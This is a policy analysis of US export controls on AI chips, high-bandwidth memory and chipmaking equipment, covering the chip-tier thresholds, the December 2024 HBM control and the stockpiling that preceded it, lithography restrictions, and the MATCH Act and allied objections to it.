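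The definitions exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and ordinary microprocessors such as central processing units (CPUs). Without these exclusions, the separate limit on memory bandwidth would catch gaming cards like the RTX 5090, and server processors could cross a limit as they improve. But the line between a CPU and an AI chip is not always clear. AMD's MI300A, for example, combines both in one package. If CPUs gain more of the circuitry that AI uses, officials will have to decide when one becomes a "similar product" to a graphics processor.

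Network switch chips may have the opposite problem, because they might fall in the covered tier if officials treat their circuits as digital processing units. Their makers market them for data centres, the fastest move far more than 1,100 GB/s, and they are not CPUs. The October 2022 rule avoided this problem by requiring fast arithmetic as well as fast links.

### Freezing the numbers

Under the April and June texts, BIS could not change the technical limits in either tier until at least 24 months after the government sent Congress a national AI strategy, for which the bill sets no deadline. After that, BIS would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

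At the recent rate, arithmetic speed at the frontier would grow about 2.6-fold in 24 months. During the freeze, BIS could apparently add products to the covered tier by widening its own entry for AI chips, since the tier includes everything classified under that entry, but it could not remove a chip that reached the law's limits. This suits legislators who mainly distrust the administration's willingness to restrict sales. Khawam noted that the freeze would last for most of President Trump's second term.

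The bill changed as it moved through Congress. The June text put no end date on the ban. A July release from Senator Jim Banks (2026) described an 18-month ban. In December, Banks's summary in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) described a ban of at least 18 months and a certification requirement for less advanced chips. That requirement focuses on American supply, existing rules on buyers and uses, and remote access. The summary gives no numerical limits, so the final tiers may differ from those above.

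Republican leaders released the final defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week and that it would have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

An 18-month ban reduces the risk of keeping an outdated cut-off, because Congress would have to revisit it in about mid-2028. By then the best American chip might be roughly twice as fast as today's. A permanent ban on every powerful chip released after January 2026 would eventually stop American companies from selling China chips that it could already make for itself.

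### What predictability costs

Exporters have good reason to value predictable rules. When the government restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025, Nvidia had little warning and took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. A published formula or a fixed date would have let it plan for the change.

But a formula updates only the level of a limit. Someone still has to notice when the limit measures the wrong property, as happened with both MTOPS and the H20. Under the SCALE draft, officials would have up to nine months to choose the measures and complete the first assessment, and then could not change any of the measures for another 24 months. If a new kind of AI model made some other property critical in the first year, officials might be unable to add it for almost two more years.

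The draft would let either of two congressional committees block the removal or modification of a measure, but not the addition of one. This distinction is sensible because leaving out a property can let through an entire class of chips, while including an unnecessary one mostly reduces sales. (Courts may strike down the committee veto, since the Supreme Court ruled against vetoes by part of Congress in 1983.) The same distinction would make sense for the waiting period. Officials could then add a property within weeks of finding a gap, while exporters would still get long notice of changes to the existing limits. Companies would lose some predictability, but only for chips that are unusually strong in a property the rule doesn't yet cover.

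## Controlling memory after it became a bottleneck

The United States restricted AI processors in October 2022, but its control on the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used with them took effect almost 26 months later, in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had bought enough HBM to build more than a million AI chips of their own.

### How memory limits an AI chip

In an HBM stack, a logic die at the bottom connects the layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, to the processor alongside. This leaves room for far more connections than with memory elsewhere on the circuit board. A stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes:

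Bandwidth = 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s

A designer can add only a limited number of stacks to make up for slow ones, because the stacks have to fit along the edges of the processor. Huawei's Ascend 910C gets 3,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth from eight stacks of HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, while Nvidia's H200 gets 4,800 GB/s from six newer stacks.

HBM also limits how many chips a company can finish. The packaging factory must mount the memory before the chip is usable, so a processor without HBM stays in storage. Slower kinds of memory exist, but in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged them unsuitable for running leading language models at scale.

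### Why the first rules left it out

Officials who wanted to deny China finished chips did not need to mention memory, since it came with the chips. The omission mattered only for Chinese companies building their own AI chips. In 2022 their main problem was finding a manufacturer for the processors, because the United States had barred TSMC from manufacturing for Huawei and SMIC had barely started 7 nm production.

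The 2022 rule restricted exports to Chinese fabs that made advanced DRAM. But it defined "advanced" by circuit size, at 18 nm or less, and HBM gets much of its advantage from stacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) acknowledged that this definition "did not capture HBM". BIS replaced it with limits on memory cell size and on the amount of memory per square millimetre, which rises as a manufacturer adds layers.

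The delay after October 2023 is harder to excuse. In a rule issued that month, BIS told chip factories to treat a large Chinese design with HBM as suspicious, so it already knew that HBM was a sign of an AI chip. Yet Chinese companies could buy HBM itself for another 13 months.

### The December 2024 control

The new control covers memory by its bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimetres

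Exporting a stack to China requires a licence if its density is above 2. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, except for foreign companies operating in China, which get a presumption of approval. The table applies the limit to four kinds of memory, using approximate areas.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GDDR7 chip from a gaming card | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | Not covered |
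| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Covered, with an exception |
| HBM2E stack | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | Covered |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Covered |

BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It limited bandwidth per unit of area, or bandwidth density, because a limit on bandwidth alone would let a chip designer switch to more, smaller stacks. Half an HBM3 stack would have half the bandwidth on half the area, so its density would still be 7.4. The control also applies to memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard.

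Stacks with a density below 3.3 can go to China without a licence under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025). The seller must be from the United States or an allied country. The company that designed the chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging factory. The finished chip has to stay below the limits for AI processors. If the factory isn't American or allied, it must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks in them and has to explain any discrepancy above 1 percent. (CSIS gave 3.3 as the limit itself, which is wrong but close to how the rule works for a buyer who meets the conditions.)

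The control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, because BIS expected its limits on processors to deal with those chips. But a very weak processor falls below the limits however much memory it carries. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, recount that several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. BIS could have avoided the problem by exempting only packages whose processor was fast enough to use the memory.

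### What a month's notice was worth

BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million stacks, and China's total from all suppliers at 13 million.

Grunewald and Akula also give 7 million stacks for the last month. They add that the US government had been signalling the control for nine months, during which Huawei and Baidu bought another 6 million. They attribute all 13 million to Samsung, whereas SemiAnalysis attributes some to other suppliers. The two accounts probably share a source, so their agreement on the total only weakly confirms it.

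An older estimate also points to stockpiling. In December 2024, the analyst Wang wrote in *Export Controls and HBM* that Chinese AI chips used about 1 percent of the world's HBM that year, while Samsung earned 20 percent of its HBM revenue in China. Even if Samsung had only a third of the world market, its Chinese customers would have bought nearly 7 percent of all HBM, several times what Chinese chips used.

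At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs if none were wasted. Elsewhere, Grunewald and Akula assume that only 70 percent of packaged chips work, which would reduce the number to about 1.1 million.

SemiAnalysis's production figures show how long the stockpile could last. It expected Huawei to ship 653,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 152,000 of the older 910B, which uses four stacks:

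Stacks used in 2025 = 653,000 × 8 + 152,000 × 4 = about 5.8 million

At that rate, the 7 million stacks from the last month alone would supply Huawei for 14 months, or about 10 months if 30 percent of the chips failed. The 29-day grace period therefore gave China roughly a year of memory for its largest AI chip programme.

### Memory becomes the limit

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues concluded that memory had replaced processor dies as the main limit on Huawei's output. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and SMIC had increased its production. They expected China to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2025.

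After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. It thought China could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough HBM for every die it could produce. SemiAnalysis argues openly for tighter controls, and its forecast rests on private estimates of factory output. But China's behaviour in trade talks that year supports the forecast. Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, and according to SemiAnalysis they did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

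Forecasts of CXMT's progress have varied widely. In December 2024 Wang put the company six to eight years behind the leading producers. A few months later Wang, in *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, revised the gap to three or four years, because CXMT was planning to make HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E, the next version, in 2027. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies would make about 7 million stacks that year, more than three times SemiAnalysis's forecast. (They wrote "dies", but their calculation only works if they meant stacks.)

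### What happened in 2026

CXMT reached HBM3E earlier than Wang had expected, but with poor results. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company was making it in small quantities. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said that CXMT would begin limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like HBM3. In late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) said that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The forecast of 7 million stacks therefore looks far too high.

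CXMT had good commercial reasons to move slowly on HBM. A worldwide memory shortage, caused largely by AI, had made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). A wafer of ordinary DRAM held more than three times as much memory as a wafer of CXMT's HBM and earned a higher margin. At the end of 2025, CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM.

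Huawei, meanwhile, was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM, and Downing could not identify who made it. It could have come from leftover stock, smuggling or an undisclosed Chinese partner. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, reported that the company would present a design with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard, at a conference in February 2027. A conference paper doesn't show that Huawei can manufacture the design in large numbers. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, reported that in early December Huawei was asking prospective customers for its Ascend 960DT processor to find their own HBM.

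Prices also suggest that memory was limiting Chinese production. Reuters reported that HBM cost several times more through unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other Chinese companies had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent. The export control and a global memory shortage both contributed. Because of the shortage, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could sell everything they made to other customers, and Wang and colleagues thought this made the three suppliers less willing to risk breaking the rules.

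The limit could ease in 2027. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to be using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. They estimated that 35 percent of its HBM3 dies worked, and that 70 percent of stacks survived assembly. A wafer holds roughly 580 dies of this size, so with eight dies in a stack:

Working stacks per wafer = 580 × 0.35 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = about 18

At 30,000 wafers a month, that comes to about 6.5 million stacks a year, enough for roughly 800,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. HBM3E is harder to make, so actual output could be much lower.

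If CXMT reaches that volume in the middle of 2027, replacement will have taken about two and a half years from the start of the control. The stockpile lasted about one year, so the shortage would last about a year and a half. More than half of the stockpile arrived after BIS had announced the control.

### Whether officials could have seen it in 2022

Several facts that pointed to HBM were public when BIS wrote its first rule:

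- Computer scientists had warned since 1994 of a "memory wall", because processors were improving much faster than memory.
- Nvidia had used HBM in its main data-centre processors since 2016.
- Chinese designers used it too. Enflame's 2021 chip had two stacks and Biren's 2022 chip had four.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were the only important producers, and CXMT did not mass-produce even HBM2 until 2024.

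Together, these facts meant that memory met most of the tests for a chokepoint. An official could also have predicted that a ban on finished AI chips would push Chinese companies to build their own.

However, the memory industry did not expect much from HBM. Wang notes that Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small. ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and the reasoning models that made memory bandwidth so valuable were almost two years away. Memory also wasn't limiting Chinese AI chips at the time. Huawei was short of processors, so a control on HBM would have had little immediate effect, and it would have given CXMT an early reason to develop its own HBM.

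Before HBM was an obvious target for export controls, other components looked just as promising. In December 2024, Wang called AI chip packaging a neglected bottleneck, since TSMC had about 90 percent of the capacity for the leading method. Nine months later, SemiAnalysis found that memory was the bottleneck.

A full ban in 2022 would therefore have been a reasonable gamble, but not an obvious one. Being wrong would have cost little, because the HBM market was worth only $4 billion in 2023 and China's share of it was probably worth a few hundred million dollars. A requirement to report sales would have been easier to justify, because it would have cost three producers very little. By 2024 the reports would have shown Chinese companies buying far more HBM than their chips could use.

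### Announcing the next control

If buyers can stockpile a good, a control on it should take effect the day the government announces it. HBM is easy to stockpile because it is small, valuable and keeps for years. Grunewald and Akula's estimate of over $1 billion for the last 7 million stacks implies roughly $150 each. Photoresist, by contrast, spoils within months, so buyers can't stockpile much of it and advance notice does less harm.

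Allied companies may still need time to adjust, but regulators can give it to them without granting everyone a grace period. In the same 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security included a temporary licence that let companies based outside China and the other embargoed countries keep using factories in those countries until the end of 2026 for products they would sell elsewhere. The extra 29 days therefore mostly helped Chinese buyers and their suppliers.

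Secrecy is harder when a control depends on allies. Grunewald and Akula would act quickly even without full agreement. But the main supplier to China was South Korean, and Patel and colleagues considered South Korea's cooperation critical to enforcement. Surprising its government with a ban could have made that cooperation harder to get.

A temporary cap on sales could protect against stockpiling while the governments talk. If Chinese companies bought 6 million stacks in the nine months before the announcement, they were buying about 670,000 a month. A cap at that level would have reduced the December shipments by 90 percent, keeping out enough memory for nearly 800,000 Ascend 910Cs before losses. The cap would have worked better if BIS had imposed it before the buying began, when the agency first raised the subject with its allies. BIS could have sent Micron a letter immediately, as it later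 did with Nvidia over the H20, but it probably needed a published rule to reach Samsung and SK Hynix.

Whenever officials restrict a finished product, they can also look for the next component that could become a bottleneck. They would list the product's main parts and identify those the target could no longer get by buying the whole product. For the A100 in 2022, the list would have included the processor die, the HBM, the packaging and the chips that link processors together. Any part with few suppliers and a long shelf life would be a good candidate for sales reporting from the day the restriction takes effect.

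## Controlling chipmaking tools and their parts, and bringing allies along

China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will end once CXMT can make enough of it, and how soon that happens depends partly on the machines CXMT can buy. Chinese fabs still import roughly four-fifths of their equipment, so a government that wants to prolong a shortage of chips or memory has a reason to control the machines, and later the parts inside them. But the United States doesn't make some of the most important machines, so it needs other governments to restrict them too.

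### Two decisions about lithography

SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML in 2018, reportedly for about $120 million. ASML had a Dutch licence to export it, but American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale and gave it intelligence on what China might do with the machine. The government did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019, and no EUV machine has ever reached China.

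Blocking the sale cost little because it came early. TSMC and Samsung had only just started commercial production with EUV, and SMIC was still starting up its 14 nm process, which doesn't need it. ASML lost one sale, worth about 1 percent of its revenue that year. The Dutch government didn't need a new rule, because EUV was already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group to which the Netherlands belongs. Officials only had to withhold a licence.

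Immersion DUV machines escaped the same list because of a formula. Wassenaar covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nm, or that can print features of 45 nm or smaller. It estimates the smallest feature like this:

Smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K describes how close the fab gets to the physical limit of the optics. The list sets K at 0.35. An immersion machine uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its smallest feature is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nm, just outside the limit. But engineers can get K close to 0.25, which is the physical minimum for one exposure and the value American rules now use. With K at 0.25, the smallest feature is 36 nm. The formula also assumes a single exposure, while multipatterning combines several exposures to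 make finer patterns.

SMIC used that method to make a 7 nm chip, which analysts at TechInsights found inside a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. The Dutch control on immersion DUV machines took effect in September 2023 and covered only the newest models. It defined them by their overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one layer with another, because multipatterning depends on it. The United States added two older models in October 2023, but only for fabs that make advanced chips, so other Chinese fabs can still buy them.

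The Dutch government announced its plan in March 2023, and ASML could ship some of the newly controlled machines under existing licences until the end of the year, so buyers had plenty of notice. ASML reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 46 percent in the third. The company said it was mostly filling old orders while other customers delayed theirs, and many of the machines were for older processes, so stockpiling probably explains only part of the rise.

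| | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers began commercial production | 2019 | About 2007 |
| Restrictions on sales to China began | 2019 | September 2023 |
| Foreign machines in China | None | About 350 |
| Best Chinese version | A prototype | Five machines, which fabs were testing in July 2026 |

The figure of 350 machines comes from *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in the field and values the machines at over $25 billion. At five machines a year, Shanghai Aishengna would need 70 years to build as many.

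China's EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year, and that it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The 15-watt light source that a Shanghai company showed in October 2026 is another indication of the gap with ASML. ASML's production machines in 2019 had sources of about 250 watts and could process around 170 wafers an hour. Less light means longer exposures, so a similar machine with a 15-watt source would process about 10 wafers an hour (170 × 15 ÷ 250).

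The EUV decision is the best example of a control that came early enough, but the technology was already proven by then. Two leading chipmakers were using EUV by 2019. Officials only had to predict that China would want it, which was easy because every leading fab was moving to EUV. In the late 1990s, EUV was one of several candidates to replace existing lithography, along with X-rays and beams of electrons or ions, and an official who tried to pick the winner then could easily have been wrong.

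Controls on a chipmaking technology are useful after leading companies adopt it and before the rival can use it in volume. That period began in 2019 for EUV and has not ended, but for immersion DUV it ended long before 2023.

### Why controls move upstream

An export control leaves the target with a next-best option, which then becomes the obvious thing to restrict. Chinese companies that couldn't buy AI chips turned to SMIC. SMIC couldn't buy the newest tools, so it kept its existing ones running and bought more from Chinese toolmakers, which depend on foreign parts. The October 2022 rule already barred American engineers from servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs. In December 2024, BIS put many Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List. The MATCH Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would tighten restrictions on both servicing and parts.

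Restricting the servicing of chipmaking tools can affect output within months. How much a restriction covers depends on how it defines servicing. The US House version of the MATCH Act from June 2026 includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. It also includes sharing good maintenance practices.

@lithos_graphein thinks that ending the servicing of lithography machines would be a disaster for the United States. While ASML services the machines in China, it protects their secrets. If it had to leave, Chinese engineers would be free to take 350 machines apart. They could also collect the machines' operating data, which the fabs can't see now and which ASML uses to improve its designs. On this view there is no hurry, because Chinese fabs that can buy some ASML machines will never give a Chinese toolmaker enough business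 to catch up.

The claim about machine data rests mostly on the engineer's own experience. The point about competition has better support. The article notes that Nikon makes immersion machines as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs, and Nikon's market share of 1.3 percent fits that. However, Nikon's customers could always choose ASML, whereas Chinese fabs under a complete ban would have to work with whatever Shanghai Aishengna delivered. That supports the engineer's warning about a ban, but it also makes Nikon's record weak evidence of what would happen after one.

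To copy an immersion machine, Chinese engineers would also have to make its lenses, stages and light sources. They have worked alongside these machines for well over a decade without managing this at scale. A government that expects AI to become decisive within three years might accept the risk of copying in return for lower Chinese chip output now, but one that wants China to keep depending on foreign tools probably shouldn't. Under a licence requirement, officials could take a middle course by approving repairs and refusing upgrades that improve a machine's accuracy.

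Controls on parts take effect more slowly than controls on whole tools, except when the parts are spares. A Chinese toolmaker that loses a supplier delivers fewer or worse machines, fabs notice the effect on their output a year or more later, and AI companies feel it later still. The advantage of controlling parts is that one control could hold back many Chinese toolmakers at once. For example, their etching and deposition tools all need radio-frequency generators.

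The trouble is that many of these parts have ordinary uses. The table covers the candidates that the MATCH Act names.

| Part | What it does in a chipmaking tool | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer in place | Display factories, but little else |
| DUV light source | Produces the light that prints the pattern | Eye surgery, display factories |
| Radio-frequency power generator | Energises the gas that etches or coats the wafer | Solar panels, coated glass, industrial heating |
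| Impedance matching network | Stops power from bouncing back to the generator | Radio transmitters |
| Optics and other lasers | Focus light and measure positions | Microscopes, metal cutting, telecoms |

Lasers that correct eyesight use the same gas and the same 193 nm wavelength as an immersion DUV machine. A rule on DUV light sources would therefore need a limit on power or colour purity to avoid covering these lasers. Such a limit is harder to find for power generators, because a factory that coats window glass may need one as powerful as a chip factory does.

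Suppose one generator in 20 goes to a company making advanced chip tools. Requiring a licence for every generator would produce 19 unnecessary applications for each useful one. Officials could instead require licences only for sales to known toolmakers, but a small part is hard to trace when it passes through two or three distributors.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act is meant to settle in advance how the United States will keep finding chokepoints and what it will do if allies don't restrict them. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026. The June version, which he proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill, sets out a complete procedure.

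The procedure starts with a review. Within 90 days of the law's passage, and then every year for five years, the heads of BIS and the State Department would list all "key chokepoint" chipmaking equipment, including components. They would also list the key fabs in China and other countries of concern.

A tool or part goes on the list if officials find that no country of concern makes it both in high volume and with capabilities comparable to those of American and allied products. Shanghai Aishengna's immersion machine is not made in high volume, and that alone would put its foreign equivalents on the list. Some Chinese tools for cleaning wafers or for older kinds of etching might meet both conditions, which would keep their foreign equivalents off the list.

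Whether AI depends on the item isn't part of this test. Officials are supposed to list equipment that warrants control for national security, but they could decide that a part warrants it years before anyone knows how much the part matters, as long as China can't make it. That makes the MATCH Act more anticipatory than a limit based on products like the A100, but it also means the list could become very long.

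Some equipment would be on the list whatever the review found, including everything in two main US control entries for chipmaking equipment as they stood on 1 January 2026. Immersion DUV machines would also be on it, because the text borrows their description from a lesser entry and removes one of that entry's conditions. Foreign immersion machines would apparently stay on the list even if China began making good ones in volume. By contrast, BIS was free to drop its control on dry etching tools in 2015 when it found a Chinese equivalent.

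The text makes it hard for officials to leave parts out. They must consider each candidate in the table above, and if they exclude one, they must explain why and certify that the government has "no information indicating" that it qualifies. That standard is very demanding, because even one market report might count as such information. For electrostatic chucks, a report showing that a few foreign companies dominate sales might be enough, even if officials thought China could replace the chucks in two years.

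The rules for key fabs would be broader still, covering almost any item the United States can claim authority over, including foreign goods with any controlled American content. The list of fabs would include those making advanced chips and every facility of a Chinese toolmaker. A pump or an ordinary computer could need a licence if the buyer were one of these companies.

American diplomats would start negotiating with supplier countries as soon as the law passed. In the text, "allies" means any countries that make chokepoint equipment and aren't countries of concern, so a neutral country with one important parts maker would count. After 240 days the agencies would have to certify that all the allies had adopted equivalent controls, or give Congress a list of those that hadn't. The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if a government was taking concrete steps.

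The United States would then extend its own rules to exports from any country that had not acted. It has strong leverage because foreign tools contain American parts. ASML's DUV light sources, for example, come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. BIS could forbid the use of those light sources in machines for China, which would stop the sale of those machines without any Dutch decision. It could also remove allied countries' current exemptions from the foreign direct product rule. BIS would write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the penalties.

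A country could exempt itself from these rules by adopting equivalent ones. If it later weakened its own rules, even just by approving more licences, the United States would have to reimpose the US rules within 60 days of finding out.

The law would expire after five years. BIS could probably keep the regulations it had already written, but it would no longer have to update the list or act against allies. Five years is a sensible limit for a law based on today's supply chain, since by then China may make some of these tools in volume and chipmakers may depend on different ones.

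### How the bill changed

The House published three versions of the bill between April and June. The first was the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Baumgartner offered a replacement, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in committee 18 days later. The third version, a June amendment, kept most of the replacement's terms.

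| Provision | Original, 2 April | Replacement, 20 April, and amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for US rules and allied controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension for allies | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to supply key fabs | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at key fabs | Denial | Licence required |
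| Chinese companies named as warranting full controls | 15 | None |

The original bill would also have banned sales of cryogenic etch tools throughout China. These machines cut deep, narrow holes into a chilled wafer, and memory makers want them for flash chips with hundreds of layers. Later versions dropped the ban, though officials could still add such tools after a review.

The April replacement also compared Chinese tools with the product of the "global market leader", which for lithography is ASML, whereas the June text would have officials compare them with products sold by the United States and its allies. A Chinese tool that matched only a weaker allied product might therefore count as comparable, and the foreign versions could come off the list sooner.

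The final text came out on 8 December. Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a negotiated version of the defence bill that the committee reported in June and the House passed in July. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, gives the main terms of the MATCH Act section. Commerce must issue rules within 150 days, as in the original bill. The section names immersion DUV machines and two kinds of tool for joining chips, those for advanced hybrid bonding and those for thermocompression bonding. If allies don't keep pace, the United States will extend its controls to their equipment.

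Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can now sell to China. Neither account mentions the annual review, the named parts or the five-year limit, so those provisions may differ from the June text.

Restricting bonding tools addresses future needs more than the other restrictions do. HBM makers already use thermocompression bonding to join the layers of a stack. For taller stacks, the industry expects to need hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder bumps in between. The final bill therefore restricts one tool that CXMT needs now and another that it may need in a few years. It also involves more countries, since the leading makers of these tools include Besi in the Netherlands and Hanmi in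 South Korea.

The wait before the rules take effect still matters. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the rules would be due 150 days later, by 19 May 2027. At its 2021 to 2024 rate of about 45 DUV machines a year, China would import about 18 more in that time. The June text, with the full extension, would have given allies 300 days, enough for China to import about 37. Buyers who know a ban is coming will try to get more than that, as they did with HBM. Bonding tools are also much smaller and easier to stockpile than lithography machines. The June text required officials to report what they were doing to prevent stockpiling, but only if they used the extension.

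### Why allies shorten the horizon

A country that restricts its own tools before other supplier countries do may only shift sales to foreign competitors. After the October 2022 rule, American makers of etching and deposition tools had to leave advanced Chinese fabs, while Tokyo Electron, their main Japanese competitor, could still sell to those fabs. Japan's own controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect only in July 2023. This doesn't happen when only one country makes the tool, as with EUV. But a new technology often has several possible suppliers in different countries, and their governments would all have to agree that it was worth restricting before any of them had seen it used.

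The usual place to reach such an agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 as the successor to CoCom. Its 42 members update a common list once a year, and each applies it through its own laws. Any member, including Russia, can block a change to the list. Unlike CoCom's members, who could veto each other's individual exports to the Soviet bloc, Wassenaar's members cannot stop one another from granting an export licence.

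Even before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar members could take several years to agree on a new entry to the control list. Since then, governments have increasingly adopted controls without the group's agreement. In September 2024, BIS published controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools that Wassenaar had not adopted, and it exempted exports to countries with equivalent national rules. This is faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but each government still has to be convinced to adopt the controls.

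Allies are usually convinced by evidence of harm that already exists. The Dutch government could refuse the EUV sale because the item was on an agreed list and the government had seen intelligence about one particular buyer. It controlled immersion DUV only after SMIC's 7 nm chip had come to light, more than two and a half years after talks with the United States began. By then the evidence was very good, but the machines were already in China.

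An official who wants to restrict a part that might matter in 2032 can't yet point to a chip made with it. The official has to rely on forecasts, which a government whose companies would lose sales has good reason to doubt. The United States can move somewhat earlier by acting alone, but only on items for which it has no foreign competitors. The MATCH Act's threat is meant to make allies decide faster, but it doesn't give them better evidence, so it probably works best for tools whose importance is undisputed, such as immersion DUV.

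*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) urges the United States to rally its partners around controls on equipment critical to China's military ambitions. The military argument is more likely to persuade European governments than an appeal to keep America's lead in AI. It also limits the controls to equipment that can be linked to a military use.

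### Objections from the Netherlands and China

The Dutch government objects to the U.S. bill because it believes the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies may sell to China. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was going to Washington to try to stop the bill, and that Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Jetten had promised to do "everything in their power" against it. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

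ASML also stands to lose revenue. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of its total, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Together these figures imply a total revenue of around $45 billion, so the estimate seems to assume that ASML would lose nearly all of its Chinese business. The actual loss should be smaller, because ASML also sells older kinds of lithography machine that the act doesn't name, and foreign-owned fabs in China are partly exempt. It would still be far larger than the loss of the single sale that ASML gave up in 2019.

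The exemption covers fabs that existed when the law passed, as long as a company from outside the countries of concern still owns and runs them. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory fabs in China and should benefit. This removes an obvious reason for South Korea to resist, but lets some restricted machines keep entering China. A new Samsung fab there would not qualify, and an existing one would lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it.

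Some American legislators also had doubts. Senator Ruben Gallego called the bill too broad and suggested that it might have to wait until 2027, IO+ reported on the day the final text appeared. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, had approved the chip measures for inclusion the week before, according to The Business Times.

Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Baumgartner defends the act as a way to stop China from buying the world's best chipmaking machines. The June text also presents it as a way to level the playing field. It tells officials not to use the extension in a way that would put American toolmakers at a disadvantage to allied ones, and it says that nothing in the act directs them to adopt American controls that allied controls don't match in effect. A level playing field is a reasonable demand from an American company that lost Chinese customers in 2022 while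 its Japanese competitor kept them, but it does little to answer the Dutch complaint that Washington would be writing their rules.

China's government objected in July, when the three chip measures were heading into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could also retaliate through its export licences for rare earths and magnets, which could affect Dutch and Japanese toolmakers as well as American ones. An ally that follows Washington therefore risks both lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

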